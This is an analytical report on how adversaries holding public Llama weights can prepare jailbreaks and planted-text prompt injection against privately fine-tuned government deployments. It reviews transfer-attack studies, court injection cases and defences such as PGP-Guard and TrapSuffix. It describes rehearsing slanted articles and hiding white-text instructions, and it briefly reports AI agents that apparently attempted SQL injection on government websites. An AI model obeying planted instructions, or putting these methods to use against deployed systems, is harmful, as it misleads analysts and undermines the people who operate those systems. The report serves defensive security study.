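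The weights also give access to internal signals. An attacker who has them can calculate how close a refused input came to succeeding and which changes would bring it closer, while an outsider learns only that it failed. Tan and colleagues used such signals to study jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. From the internal signals of the public Llama 2 7B, they predicted whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had never seen. The predictions were right about 75 percent of the time or more. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many jailbreaks carried over, because if only a quarter did, always predicting failure would also be right 75 percent of the time. Still, an adversary that can predict even roughly which attacks will work needs less contact with the target.

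An adversary can also build stand-ins for the target by fine-tuning the public model. Tan and colleagues describe an attacker that trains several versions on data unrelated to the target's task and looks for attacks that work on all of them. A foreign military could probably do better against a model like Defense Llama, because much American doctrine and all the main treaties on armed conflict are public. A stand-in trained on those texts should resemble the target more closely than one trained on mathematics problems, though it would still lack whatever private material the developer used.

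Finally, an adversary can test in advance how the deployed model may respond to a report. A foreign ministry could write 20 drafts of a statement, have Llama summarise each one many times and publish the draft whose summaries suit it best. That draft need not contain a hidden instruction or even a false sentence, so a filter would have nothing to find. This is an inference from how the models work, and the evidence on jailbreaks does not show how well it would succeed.

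More rehearsal gives an adversary a more precise estimate of how its own copy behaves, but not of how the deployed version behaves. If 60 of 100 summaries from the adversary's copy leave out an awkward fact, the standard error of that 60 percent is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. After 10,000 runs it falls to about half a point, but the deployed version may still leave the fact out 20 percent of the time or 90 percent.

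An attack found this way can also be reused. Tan and colleagues point out that a weakness in a public model may threaten every version derived from it, including versions not yet deployed. An adversary can therefore start preparing before it has a target.

### What possession leaves out

The public weights are only one part of a working system. The table lists what an adversary without any contact with the deployment (no-box access) still lacks.

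| What the adversary lacks | Consequence for an attack | How it might narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights and private training data | It cannot try the attack on the target itself | Train stand-ins on public doctrine |
| The operator's standing instructions to the model | Rehearsed answers may differ from real ones | Guess from the vendor's product documents |
| The private documents the system searches | Planted text competes with material it has never seen | Study which public sources analysts tend to cite |
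| The tools connected to the model | It does not know what a misled model could do | Read contracts and announcements |
| A network connection | It depends on others to carry text in, and has no ready way to get data out | Publish where the system collects |
| Feedback from the target | It cannot tell whether an attack worked | Watch for a visible reaction |
| Certainty about which model is in use | It may prepare on the wrong one | Read announcements |

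The lack of feedback is probably the adversary's most serious handicap. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot sees each answer and adjusts the next attempt. A foreign service that plants a document for a classified system to read may never learn whether the collector missed it, it had no effect on the model, or an analyst dismissed it. The service can improve the attack on its own copy of the model, but it cannot correct for differences between that copy and the target system.

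An adversary's uncertainty about which model is in use is a weaker protection. Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which public model the target came from but not the training data, method or settings. Public announcements often make that assumption realistic. Scale AI disclosed that Defense Llama is based on Llama 3, so an adversary could prepare using both sizes Meta first released. Amazon named exact model versions for its government cloud. An outsider cannot easily learn whether a system announced in 2024 still runs the same model.

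All of this assumes the fine-tuned weights stay private. An adversary that captured them, for example on a stolen laptop, would also have white-box access to the deployed model.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the search for a key

Military cryptographers faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when armies had begun to send orders by telegraph and an enemy could capture codebooks carried into the field. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Another allowed for one secret, a key that the correspondents could remember and change at will. Cryptographers now combine these two ideas in Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

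American security officials once applied this rule by assuming that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin, according to a former official at the National Security Agency's computer security center. Officials don't need to assume this about an open-weight model, because the developer puts a copy online for everyone.

A deployed Llama clearly meets one half of Kerckhoffs's description, since the opponent knows the system, but it is much less clear that the model has a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defenses of machine learning systems, gives two conditions that a secret should generally meet before a defense relies on it. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an adversary who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret.

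The identity of the public model is a poor secret to rely on, because a press release can reveal it and replacing the model means rebuilding the system on another one.

The operator's standing instructions are only text, so they are easy to replace. Users can often get a chatbot to reveal its instructions, but an outsider with no access to a classified network cannot try. Replacing the instructions does not reliably stop an adversary, though, because a planted document that works under one set may work just as well under the next.

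Private fine-tuning is the best candidate for a secret that the adversary lacks. An adversary without access cannot extract it, but the operator can replace it only by training and testing the model again. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defense for image classifiers with the same drawback. A secret key controls how the system transforms each picture before classifying it, and changing the key means retraining the classifier. The key is arbitrary, but an agency chooses its fine-tuning data for their usefulness, so two agencies that train Llama on the same doctrine may end up with rather similar models.

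Fine-tuning also differs from a key in that partial knowledge of it can help an adversary. With a good cipher, an almost correct key reveals nothing. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) presents a language model that resists partial knowledge in a similar way. The developer publishes the weights but hides private knowledge in them, which can be unlocked with a secret list of swaps among the weights. In the experiments, someone who knew 85 percent of the key could recover hardly more than someone who knew 5 percent. This design protects the hidden knowledge, but once the owner unlocks the model, it might still follow an instruction in a document planted by an adversary.

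An adversary targeting a privately fine-tuned Llama can develop attacks on the public model, which resembles it, and some of those attacks will also work on the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may make them less reliable, but nothing in an ordinary Llama deployment protects it the way a secret key protects an encrypted message. Network isolation is the main barrier to outsiders, but it controls access and does not make the model harder to mislead.

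The principle also helps the defender, who knows more than the adversary does. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) connects Kerckhoffs's principle with white-box testing, which measures a defense most accurately because it permits the strongest attacks. An agency can run such tests on its actual fine-tuned version, while a foreign service has to use a stand-in. Carlini and colleagues note that a system that withstands white-box attacks also withstands attackers with less access, but that the reverse does not hold. They also warn that a defense may survive testing only because the testers did not try hard enough.

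### A planted report on a classified network

An intelligence agency might run a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on a classified network to summarise foreign web reports for its analysts. A foreign service that wants those analysts to believe an unusual naval exercise is routine might use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads in the hope that the model will follow them. This can work because language models do not separate instructions from other data, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) explains. The service might instead publish an ordinary-looking article after testing its wording on the public Llama 3 8B.

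Between publication and an analyst's decision, the attack can fail at seven points:

1. The collection software may never fetch the article. It probably follows a list of established sites, so a new website with no readers is a poor choice. A service that already controls a news outlet has a better chance.
2. Screening may stop the article on its way into the classified network. Converting web pages to plain text is not enough, however. Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*, a Czech report on hidden instructions in court files, notes that software can pick up characters printed in the same colour as the background. After conversion, these look like any other text.
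3. The summariser may leave the article out. If an analyst asks about the exercise, the system might pick ten reports out of several hundred, or cut a long article before the planted passage.
4. The model may not respond as it did in rehearsal. It has different training and different standing instructions, and it reads the article alongside reports that the foreign service has never seen.
5. A check on the output may catch the problem. For example, a second model could flag a claim that only one source supports.
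6. The analyst may open the original article, or compare the summary with satellite images and notice that the ships are carrying live ammunition.
7. The decision may not depend on the summary. A commander with good radar coverage may not care what a foreign website says about an exercise.

Holding the weights mostly helps an adversary get the response it wants from the model. It may also help a little with selection and output checks, if the operator uses public models for those too. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 50 percent chance of getting past each of the other six points, and so gets past all six about once in 64 attempts. If work on the public weights raises the chance of the desired response from 10 to 60 percent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises sixfold, from 0.16 to 0.94 percent, so it still fails more than 99 times in 100.

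A patient adversary would plant many articles. If it planted 200 and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 27 percent without the weights and 85 percent with them. In reality the outcomes would be linked, because a filter that catches one article will probably catch similar ones, and 200 articles with the same odd emphasis might expose the operation. The true chance for a campaign could therefore be far lower. But the calculation shows why a low success rate for a single article is little comfort if publishing another costs almost nothing.

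The model itself can be the weak point. Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that, in a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint, hidden text redirected an unprotected email summariser. A classified system should have several protections that this one lacked.

Human review can fail too, even when nobody is attacking, and let a chatbot's false statement set off a military operation. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays a CNN account of an American intelligence report written with a chatbot's help. The report wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship as material for nuclear weapons. Officials caught the error in time, but service members were already preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air.

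The foreign service in the example can only influence what analysts believe. To steal documents, it would also need the planted text to make the system send them out, which is difficult on an isolated network.

### Looking for a real case

No public report seems to describe an attacker using a model's public weights to prepare an attack on a government AI system built on the same weights. A threat report or incident database may include such an attack that the press has not covered. The closest published cases involve courts, and those required no knowledge of any model's weights.

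In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit added instructions for AI models in tiny white type to a filing, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. The judge noticed them on a printout and ordered him to file on paper and in person from then on. The attempt could not have worked, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) therefore classes it as a hazard rather than an incident.

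A case from Brazil comes closer because the court did use AI. In May 2026 a labor court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers about R$84,000, or US$16,000, over hidden text in a claim. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that Galileu, a generative AI system that Brazil's labor courts use nationally, flagged and blocked the text, and the judge then checked it himself. The attack failed at screening, one of the seven points above.

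The court's system may not have been the target. The hidden text told an AI to contest the claim only superficially, which would make more sense as an instruction to the opposing party's AI, since a court doesn't contest claims. The judgment allowed for either target. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that the lawyers denied trying to influence the judge and said they wanted to protect their client from AI. Brazil's bar association later lifted one lawyer's suspension after a technical check did not confirm that she had touched the electronic file, according to Centrum.cz.

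In December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor gave an unscreened document containing hidden text to Vincent, a legal AI assistant on a platform whose customers include governments. Mondaq reports that Vincent then displayed a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to the attacker. Vincent's developer fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it. This was a demonstration on a commercial product, and the attack again required no access to weights.

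Some other incidents involve governments and AI but are not attacks on a government's model. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, describes AI agents that apparently tried to hack the websites of the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive while looking for public data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is a better parallel for the planted article. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and follow-up work that found popular chatbots citing its sites. The network has therefore gotten planted text in front of commercial models, but ExecutiveGov doesn't mention any use of weights to prepare that text.

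Surveys of the web have found many crude attempts at prompt injection. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, concludes that text meant to interfere with language models is already present on real websites. Google searched a public archive of web pages for such text and had to discard many false alarms, such as articles explaining the technique. The archive adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks and inferred that attackers were not yet using the latest research at scale. This is useful evidence about mass attacks, but the search did not cover social media and would very likely have missed an ordinary news article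 that someone had tested in advance for one particular reader.

Governments have reason to expect more attempts. Help Net Security reports that in a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82 percent said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warns state and local governments that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and gain access to systems.

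The absence of a known attack prepared on public weights is stronger evidence that none has happened when such an attack would be more likely to become public. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one has already taken place. If there was a 90 percent chance that it would have become known, the absence of a known case should lower the official's estimate to about 9 percent. If that chance was only 2 percent, the estimate should barely move, to 49.5 percent.

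Court cases are closer to the first figure, because filings and judgments are usually public. Attacks on classified systems are closer to the second, because the victim might not notice and would probably keep the matter secret if it did. Even an investigator who found the planted document might be unable to tell whether its author had tested it on Llama or written it without testing. In the case of the Chinese ship, CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. The lack of a public case suggests that such attacks are not both common and conspicuous, but it is very weak evidence that no capable intelligence service has tried one.

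## Measuring whether attacks built on the public model work on a fine-tuned version

In the planted-report example, the attack's success depended largely on whether the deployed Llama would respond as the adversary's copy had in rehearsal. The success rates in that example were illustrative. Tan and colleagues measured actual success rates for jailbreaks by developing attacks on public models and counting how many also worked on fine-tuned versions.

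### How the experiment worked

The attacker in this experiment has white-box access to a public model and no-box access to the target, but knows that the target is a fine-tuned version of that model.

Tan and colleagues chose eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B, two generations of Qwen, and one model each from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Baichuan families. They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets, two with general instructions, two with programming tasks and one with school mathematics, which gave them 40 fine-tuned models to attack. Almost none of the public or fine-tuned models complied with plain harmful requests, so fine-tuning had left the refusals largely intact, and later successes came from the attacks.

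The main test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. For each request, an attack method produced a prompt on the public model, and the researchers tried that prompt on the fine-tuned versions. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The main measure was the transfer success rate:

transfer success rate = prompts that succeed on both models / all prompts

If 40 of 100 prompts succeed on the public model and 30 of those 40 also succeed on the fine-tuned version, the rate over all 100 prompts is 30 percent. A low rate can mean that the attack was weak on the public model or that it did not carry over to the fine-tuned version.

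### Results for Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B is the most relevant of the eight models because Scale AI built Defense Llama from the same family. Against five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, the best attack that didn't use the public model succeeded 11.0 percent of the time on average. GCG, a widely used automated method, reached 12.4 percent when the researchers ran it on the public model and then tried the resulting prompts on the fine-tuned versions. An attacker using GCG would therefore have gained only 1.4 percentage points from holding the weights.

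The researchers' own method, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), reached 75.8 percent. It uses stand-ins, which are versions of the public model that the attacker has fine-tuned on other data. For each target, the stand-ins were the other four fine-tuned versions of the same public model. PGP favours prompts whose internal signals in the public model resemble those of jailbreaks that also worked on the stand-ins.

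With full access to each fine-tuned version, GCG succeeded 34.8 percent of the time and AutoDAN 47.0 percent. PGP did better than GCG without any access to the target, but the two differ in method as well as access. The best rival with the same access as PGP reached 36.8 percent. Comparing GCG with itself better shows how much keeping the weights private reduces attack success. Its success rate fell by about two-thirds, from 34.8 to 12.4 percent, when the attacker had only the public model.

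PGP's advantage came from both stronger prompts and better transfer. On the public Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 34 percent of the requests and PGP on 96 percent. Dividing the transfer rates by these figures suggests that about 36 percent of GCG's successful prompts also worked on a fine-tuned version, compared with 79 percent of PGP's.

PGP's rate ranged from 68 to 81 percent across the five versions. With 100 requests, the standard error of each figure is about 4 percentage points, so part of that spread may be due to chance. Its average rates on two other collections of harmful requests were 67.0 and 86.8 percent. PGP was also faster than GCG in a timing test on Llama 2 7B, taking about three minutes to produce a prompt, compared with about ten.

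### The other seven models

The table gives average success rates, in percent, over the five fine-tuned versions of each public model. The last column shows the better of GCG and AutoDAN with full access to the target.

| Public model | Best method that ignores it | GCG moved over | PGP moved over | Best rival with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.4 | 24.4 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.4 | 9.4 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
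| Llama 3 8B | 11.0 | 12.4 | 75.8 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 19.0 | 17.2 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 21.8 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2 | 30.0 | 86.2 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.2 | 24.4 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 21.8 | 39.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |

For Llama 2 7B, the first column leaves out a method that scored 40.2 percent. Tan and colleagues list it among the methods that don't use the public model, but they built its prompts partly on Llama 2 7B.

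On three of the eight models, GCG did worse than a method that didn't use the public model, so holding the weights helps only attackers who know how to use them. PGP beat both rival methods with full access on four of the models, including all three Llamas.

An attacker who guesses the wrong public model loses some of the advantage, but often not most of it. Many mismatched pairs of public and fine-tuned models still had attack success rates above 60 percent. Prompts developed on Llama 2 13B were the main exception, averaging about 37 percent on fine-tuned versions of other models. A vendor that hides which public model it fine-tuned would get some protection against PGP, but not enough to depend on.

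Tan and colleagues also tested attackers who can query the target. On the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, queries raised PGP's average from 69.6 to 79.4 percent. Two established methods that rely on queries alone reached 0 and 4 percent. Network isolation prevents an outsider from querying the model, but in this test that would have lowered PGP's average by only about ten points. Isolation helps more by making it hard for the attacker's prompt to reach the model at all.

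The attack worked with few stand-ins, even when they differed from the target. Against a version of Llama 2 7B trained on general instructions, PGP's success rate was 59 percent with one stand-in and 69 percent with four. Against a version trained on programming, it was 76 percent with no programming model among the stand-ins and 72 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. A foreign military might therefore gain less than expected from training its stand-ins on American doctrine, at least for jailbreaks.

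### Why attacks carry over

Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning preserves much of a model's internal representation, the long lists of numbers into which each layer converts a prompt. Some of these numbers affect whether the model refuses, and earlier research found that the signals for refusal are concentrated in a limited part of the representation. On this account, a jailbreak succeeds by moving the prompt's numbers out of that part. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems is unlikely to change that part much, so the same prompt can also succeed on the fine-tuned version.

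The main evidence is that the public model's signals alone predicted fairly well which jailbreaks would carry over to a fine-tuned version. In Llama 2 7B, the predictions improved with depth and levelled off at about the fifteenth layer. They also held when the unseen version was the only one trained on mathematics. But a signal can predict transfer without causing it. Two alternative predictors were slightly more accurate than the one in PGP, yet attacks that used them succeeded on only 2 or 3 percent of requests.

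Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) have since found the same kind of inheritance using a different method, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained three models from scratch on each of 25 mixtures of data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion weights each, and every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

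Two models from the same original training run failed on almost the same prompts. Their per-prompt failure rates had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Most of the similarity beyond what all the models shared therefore came from starting from the same weights, and very little came from the data. Every fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B starts from the same weights that an adversary can download.

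The difference looks smaller for the most effective prompts. Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten, 75.0 percent did the same to its sibling, 60.9 percent to a model from another run on the same data, and 58.7 percent to a model trained on different data. Many jailbreaks thus exploit general weaknesses of safety-trained models, which an attacker could find without the right weights. These models were small, though, and the siblings differed only in the order of their safety examples. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Chang and colleagues did not test models with different fine-tuning tasks.

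*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) is closer to a replication. It covers merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned versions. Attacks transferred well among merged models from the same public base, even though every model that went into them had safety training. Transfer between different bases was much weaker.

Attacks built on one model may work no better on a smaller model from the same family than on a model from a different family. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded on 41.2 percent of attempts against Llama 3.1 8B and on 37.7 percent against Qwen2.5 3B. Qwen2.5 3B belongs to the same family as the source model but is too small to contain its weights. An operator who wants to know what an adversary can rehearse on should therefore identify the exact public model and size, not just the family.

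*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Foundation-Sec, a fine-tuned cybersecurity model, with Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture. Both models judged PowerShell commands, which can control Windows computers, through broadly the same internal route, though fine-tuning had changed how much each part contributed. The result fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, but it concerns the detection of suspicious commands, so it does not show that the parts responsible for refusals survive fine-tuning in the same way.

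### LoRA, further training and quantization

An agency might retrain only some of a model's weights, and it might alter the model again before deploying it. Tan and colleagues tested several such cases on versions trained on general instructions. The table shows PGP's success rates in percent for the three Llama models.

| Treatment of the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
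| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69 | 62 | 77 |
| LoRA | 72 | 66 | 79 |
| Further training on preferences | 62 | 54 | 71 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 66 | 62 | 83 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 70 | 57 | 77 |
| Watermarking | 72 | 64 | 77 |

LoRA fine-tuning made no clear difference to how well the attacks worked. This is unsurprising because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, and the weights it added here amounted to about 0.06 percent of the full model. An agency that attaches small LoRA files to a single copy of Llama should assume that the copy's weaknesses remain.

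The further training was a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Scale AI also used for Defense Llama. It lowered the share of attacks that worked by 5 to 13 percentage points across the eight models. This was the most consistent reduction in the table, but more than half of the attacks still worked on every model. Tan and colleagues took the preferences from an existing scoring model, so the test does not show how training on a large set of new ratings by military reviewers would affect the results.

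Neither quantization nor watermarking reliably weakened the attack. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory, for example to run on a laptop in the field. Watermarking biases the model's choice of words so that software can later recognise the text.

Changing the number of training rounds or the size of each training step made little difference either, at least for Llama 2 7B. But the training was fairly light. The largest dataset had 80,000 examples, and the main experiments went through each dataset once. An agency that trained Llama on billions of words of its own documents might move it much further from the public model.

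### Tan and colleagues' defence

PGP still worked against six existing defences. On the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a filter for unnatural text left its success rate at 75.8 percent because the prompts read too much like ordinary language. A standing reminder to answer responsibly lowered the rate to 73.6 percent, and adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered it to 68.0 percent. The most effective of the six defences, another change to the fine-tuning data, lowered it to 60.6 percent.

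The researchers then proposed PGP-Guard, which the owner applies before fine-tuning. It reorders and rescales the public model's weights without changing any of its answers. Parts of the model add up the contributions of many internal units, so the owner can reorder those units without changing the sum. Where the model multiplies two numbers, the owner can double one and halve the other, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. A secret key records all the changes, and the owner fine-tunes the altered copy instead of the original.

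PGP-Guard lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 75.8 to 28.0 percent. Across the eight public models, the rate fell to between 16.4 and 33.8 percent. The defense did little harm to usefulness. On Llama 2 7B, math accuracy rose from 28.3 to 29.3 percent, and the share of answers containing valid Python code fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent.

Tan and colleagues also let the attacker guess keys at random and train stand-ins with them. After ten guesses for each of three public models, the best results averaged 29.9 percent, and each guess took about 12 hours of processor time. They acknowledge that anyone who obtained the protected weights could probably work out an approximate key, so the defence depends on keeping the deployed model from leaking.

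The reason PGP-Guard works is not obvious. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged copy gives the same answer as the public model to every prompt, so the same jailbreaks must work on it. Any protection therefore has to arise during fine-tuning. The new order of the weights should not matter there, because common training methods treat a weight the same way regardless of its position. The scale of the weights can matter, since a training step of a given size changes a small number proportionally more than a large one. But the protected and unprotected versions performed almost identically on ordinary test questions, so such a large difference on jailbreaks is surprising. An independent team should reproduce the result before an agency relies on it.

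### Earlier evidence from classifiers and image models

Researchers had found inherited weaknesses in simpler models before. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. They collected 45,688 of these models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and traced which ones developers had fine-tuned from others. They then tested ten pairs of models with six attack methods that make small changes to a text to make the model misclassify it.

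On average, 78.57 percent of the altered texts that fooled the original model also fooled the fine-tuned one, although the paper's introduction gives 71.3 percent. Neither figure is directly comparable with PGP's 75.8 percent, because Qin and colleagues counted only texts that had fooled the original model. The closest equivalents are the figures calculated above for Llama 3 8B, which are 36 percent for GCG and 79 percent for PGP.

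The classifier figure may also be too high. The test texts were English reviews, but one of the fine-tuned models was apparently made to detect harassment in Spanish tweets. That model could misjudge an English film review without any attack, and the measure would still count the error as a transfer. The fine-tuned model was easier to fool than the original in the eight pairs with the common BERT architecture, but harder to fool in the two pairs with the ELECTRA architecture.

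In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) developed attacks on CLIP, a public model that relates pictures to text. By changing images too slightly for a person to notice, they degraded the performance of more than 20 systems built on CLIP, which outlined objects, detected them, wrote captions or answered questions about pictures. The attacker had no access to any of these systems. Some attacks also worked on systems that used a version of CLIP with a different architecture.

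This matters for defense systems that read imagery as well as text, but it is weaker evidence about Llama. Many of the systems studied relied directly on CLIP's internal signals, so an image that disrupted those signals could disrupt everything that depended on them. An attacker can also change an image by tiny amounts but can change text only by whole characters or words. When Tan and colleagues adapted three techniques from image research to Llama 3 8B, the attacks succeeded 2.8 to 14.2 percent of the time. The image studies showed that a fine-tuned model can inherit the public model's weaknesses, but their methods did not carry over well to language models.

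### From open models to closed ones

Keeping weights secret gives less protection if attacks also transfer between models that share no weights. In May 2026, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues tested for such transfer in *ContextualJailbreak*, using attacks they had developed on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They sent the 40 attacks that had drawn the most harmful answers, unchanged, to five closed models and counted an attack as successful if an automatic judge gave the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

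Of the 40 attacks, 28 (70 percent) worked on GPT-5, 28 on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 36 on GPT-4o mini. Only 7 worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 82 percent for GPT-5 and from about 9 to 32 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

The weights of all five models were secret, so secrecy cannot explain the difference between GPT-5 and Claude. Better safety training or filters around the model might explain it. *JailBound* found a similar pattern, in which attacks from an open model affected Anthropic's and OpenAI's models least, followed by Google's, but its experiments could not isolate the cause either. The two studies' results for OpenAI differ, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the type of attack.

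Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues only sent the open model prompts and read its answers, so they did not need its weights. A hosted copy would have worked just as well, provided the host did not block them. The benefit of an open model was that they could practise on it. They also selected their best attacks, so the 70 percent figure does not show how well an average jailbreak would do.

These results weaken one argument for an agency to choose a closed model over a fine-tuned Llama. Even if the closed model's weights are secret, an adversary can still develop useful attacks by practicing on a different model. The case for a closed model would have to rest on how well that particular model resists attacks by people who don't have its weights.

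### How far the results apply to a government system

No one in these studies attacked a military system, and most of the models were smaller and older than those an agency would now choose. Tan and colleagues included the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but fine-tuned them only with LoRA. Within each family, the largest model was the hardest to attack. With LoRA and the same training data, PGP's success rate fell from 79 percent on Llama 3 8B to 56 percent on Llama 3 70B, and from 72 percent on Llama 2 7B to 61 percent on Llama 2 70B. Size may therefore help a little, but PGP's success rates on the 70B models were still between 52 and 64 percent.

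Fine-tuning the target on public data limits the results less than it might seem, because the attacker never used that data. PGP would have produced the same results if the dataset had been secret. It has not been tested on models fine-tuned with data of a very different kind or amount, such as a large classified archive.

Automatic judges can also distort the absolute rates. Chang and colleagues' judge counted about 53 percent of responses to jailbreaks as failures to refuse, but a check by hand lowered the estimate to about 28 percent. Tan and colleagues used a different judge with stricter rules, so their figures may not be off by as much. Comparisons between methods within a study are more reliable than any single percentage, because the same judge scored every method.

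The most important limit is that all these experiments with language models concern jailbreaks. On a classified network, only an insider could type a jailbreak, and Defense Llama already answers questions about munitions and tactics without a jailbreak.

The foreign service in the earlier example would use prompt injection or slanted text rather than jailbreaks, so the jailbreak figures cannot simply replace the illustrative ones in that example. Injected instructions might transfer better than jailbreaks because they exploit a model's general tendency to follow instructions, which fine-tuning usually preserves or strengthens. They might also transfer worse, because the jailbreaks in these tests reached the model exactly as the attacker wrote them, whereas a planted passage would be surrounded by other reports and standing instructions.

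Tan and colleagues' results contradict the claim that private fine-tuning makes a Llama system safe from jailbreaks developed on the public version, and this held for every model they tried. A vendor who makes the same claim about injected text would have to support it with tests on the deployed version. Those tests should allow for an adversary who can try many prompts and needs only one to work.

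## Making the deployed version differ from the public one and keeping the difference secret

An adversary can download Llama, but not the changes an agency has made to its own copy. Those changes protect the agency only if they make attacks developed on the public model fail, and only while they stay private. The agency can rely on the fine-tuning it does anyway, add training designed to defeat those attacks, or give its users different copies so that an attack that works on one fails on another.

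### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for a task costs nothing extra as a defence, but it does little against jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues' best attack, developed on the public Llama 3 8B, still succeeded on about three-quarters of requests against fine-tuned versions of that model.

An agency might respond by training its model more aggressively to move it further from the public one, but results from EdgeRunner AI, the company behind one of the Llama laptop models, suggest that this is difficult to do without losing accuracy. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents and websites. After more than 40 full training runs, the company found that very small training steps worked best. In three runs that differed only in step size,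 error on a 5,000-question military test was 13 percent higher than the final model's with the smallest step, 56 percent higher with a step five times as large, and 128 percent higher with a step ten times as large.

The team also wanted to keep the original model's general abilities, and largely succeeded. Across six public tests at three settings each, the fine-tuned model did significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b only once. The team did not measure whether jailbreaks carried over. But a developer who takes small steps and preserves general abilities keeps the model close to the public one, which adversaries can use to practice their attacks.

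### TrapSuffix

Some jailbreaks add a string of words or characters, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. Attack programs find these suffixes by repeatedly changing part of one, measuring whether the model has become more likely to comply, and keeping the changes that help. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter that misleads this search. They choose 100 rare strings as traps and train the model so that inserting a trap registers as progress in the attack program's measurements but rarely produces a harmful answer.

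Let L(S) measure how unlikely the model is to give the harmful answer after suffix S, so that the attacker wants L to be low. One part of the training adds the penalty

max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + 0.42)

where S is a random suffix and S′ is the same suffix with a trap inserted. The penalty disappears only once the trap looks better to the attacker by at least 0.42. Another part of the training pushes L(S′) up, so that the trap seldom leads to a real jailbreak. Two more parts steer the search towards the traps and teach the model to answer them with something harmless that isn't a refusal. Many attack programs take the absence of a refusal as success and stop there.

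Du and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. In the test most relevant to a deployed Llama, they built attack suffixes on each public model and tried them on the version with the adapter. This matches the position of an adversary that holds the public weights but cannot reach the target. The success rate was zero for all three. Against the models without the adapter, the same attack method had succeeded on 89, 38 and 81 percent of requests.

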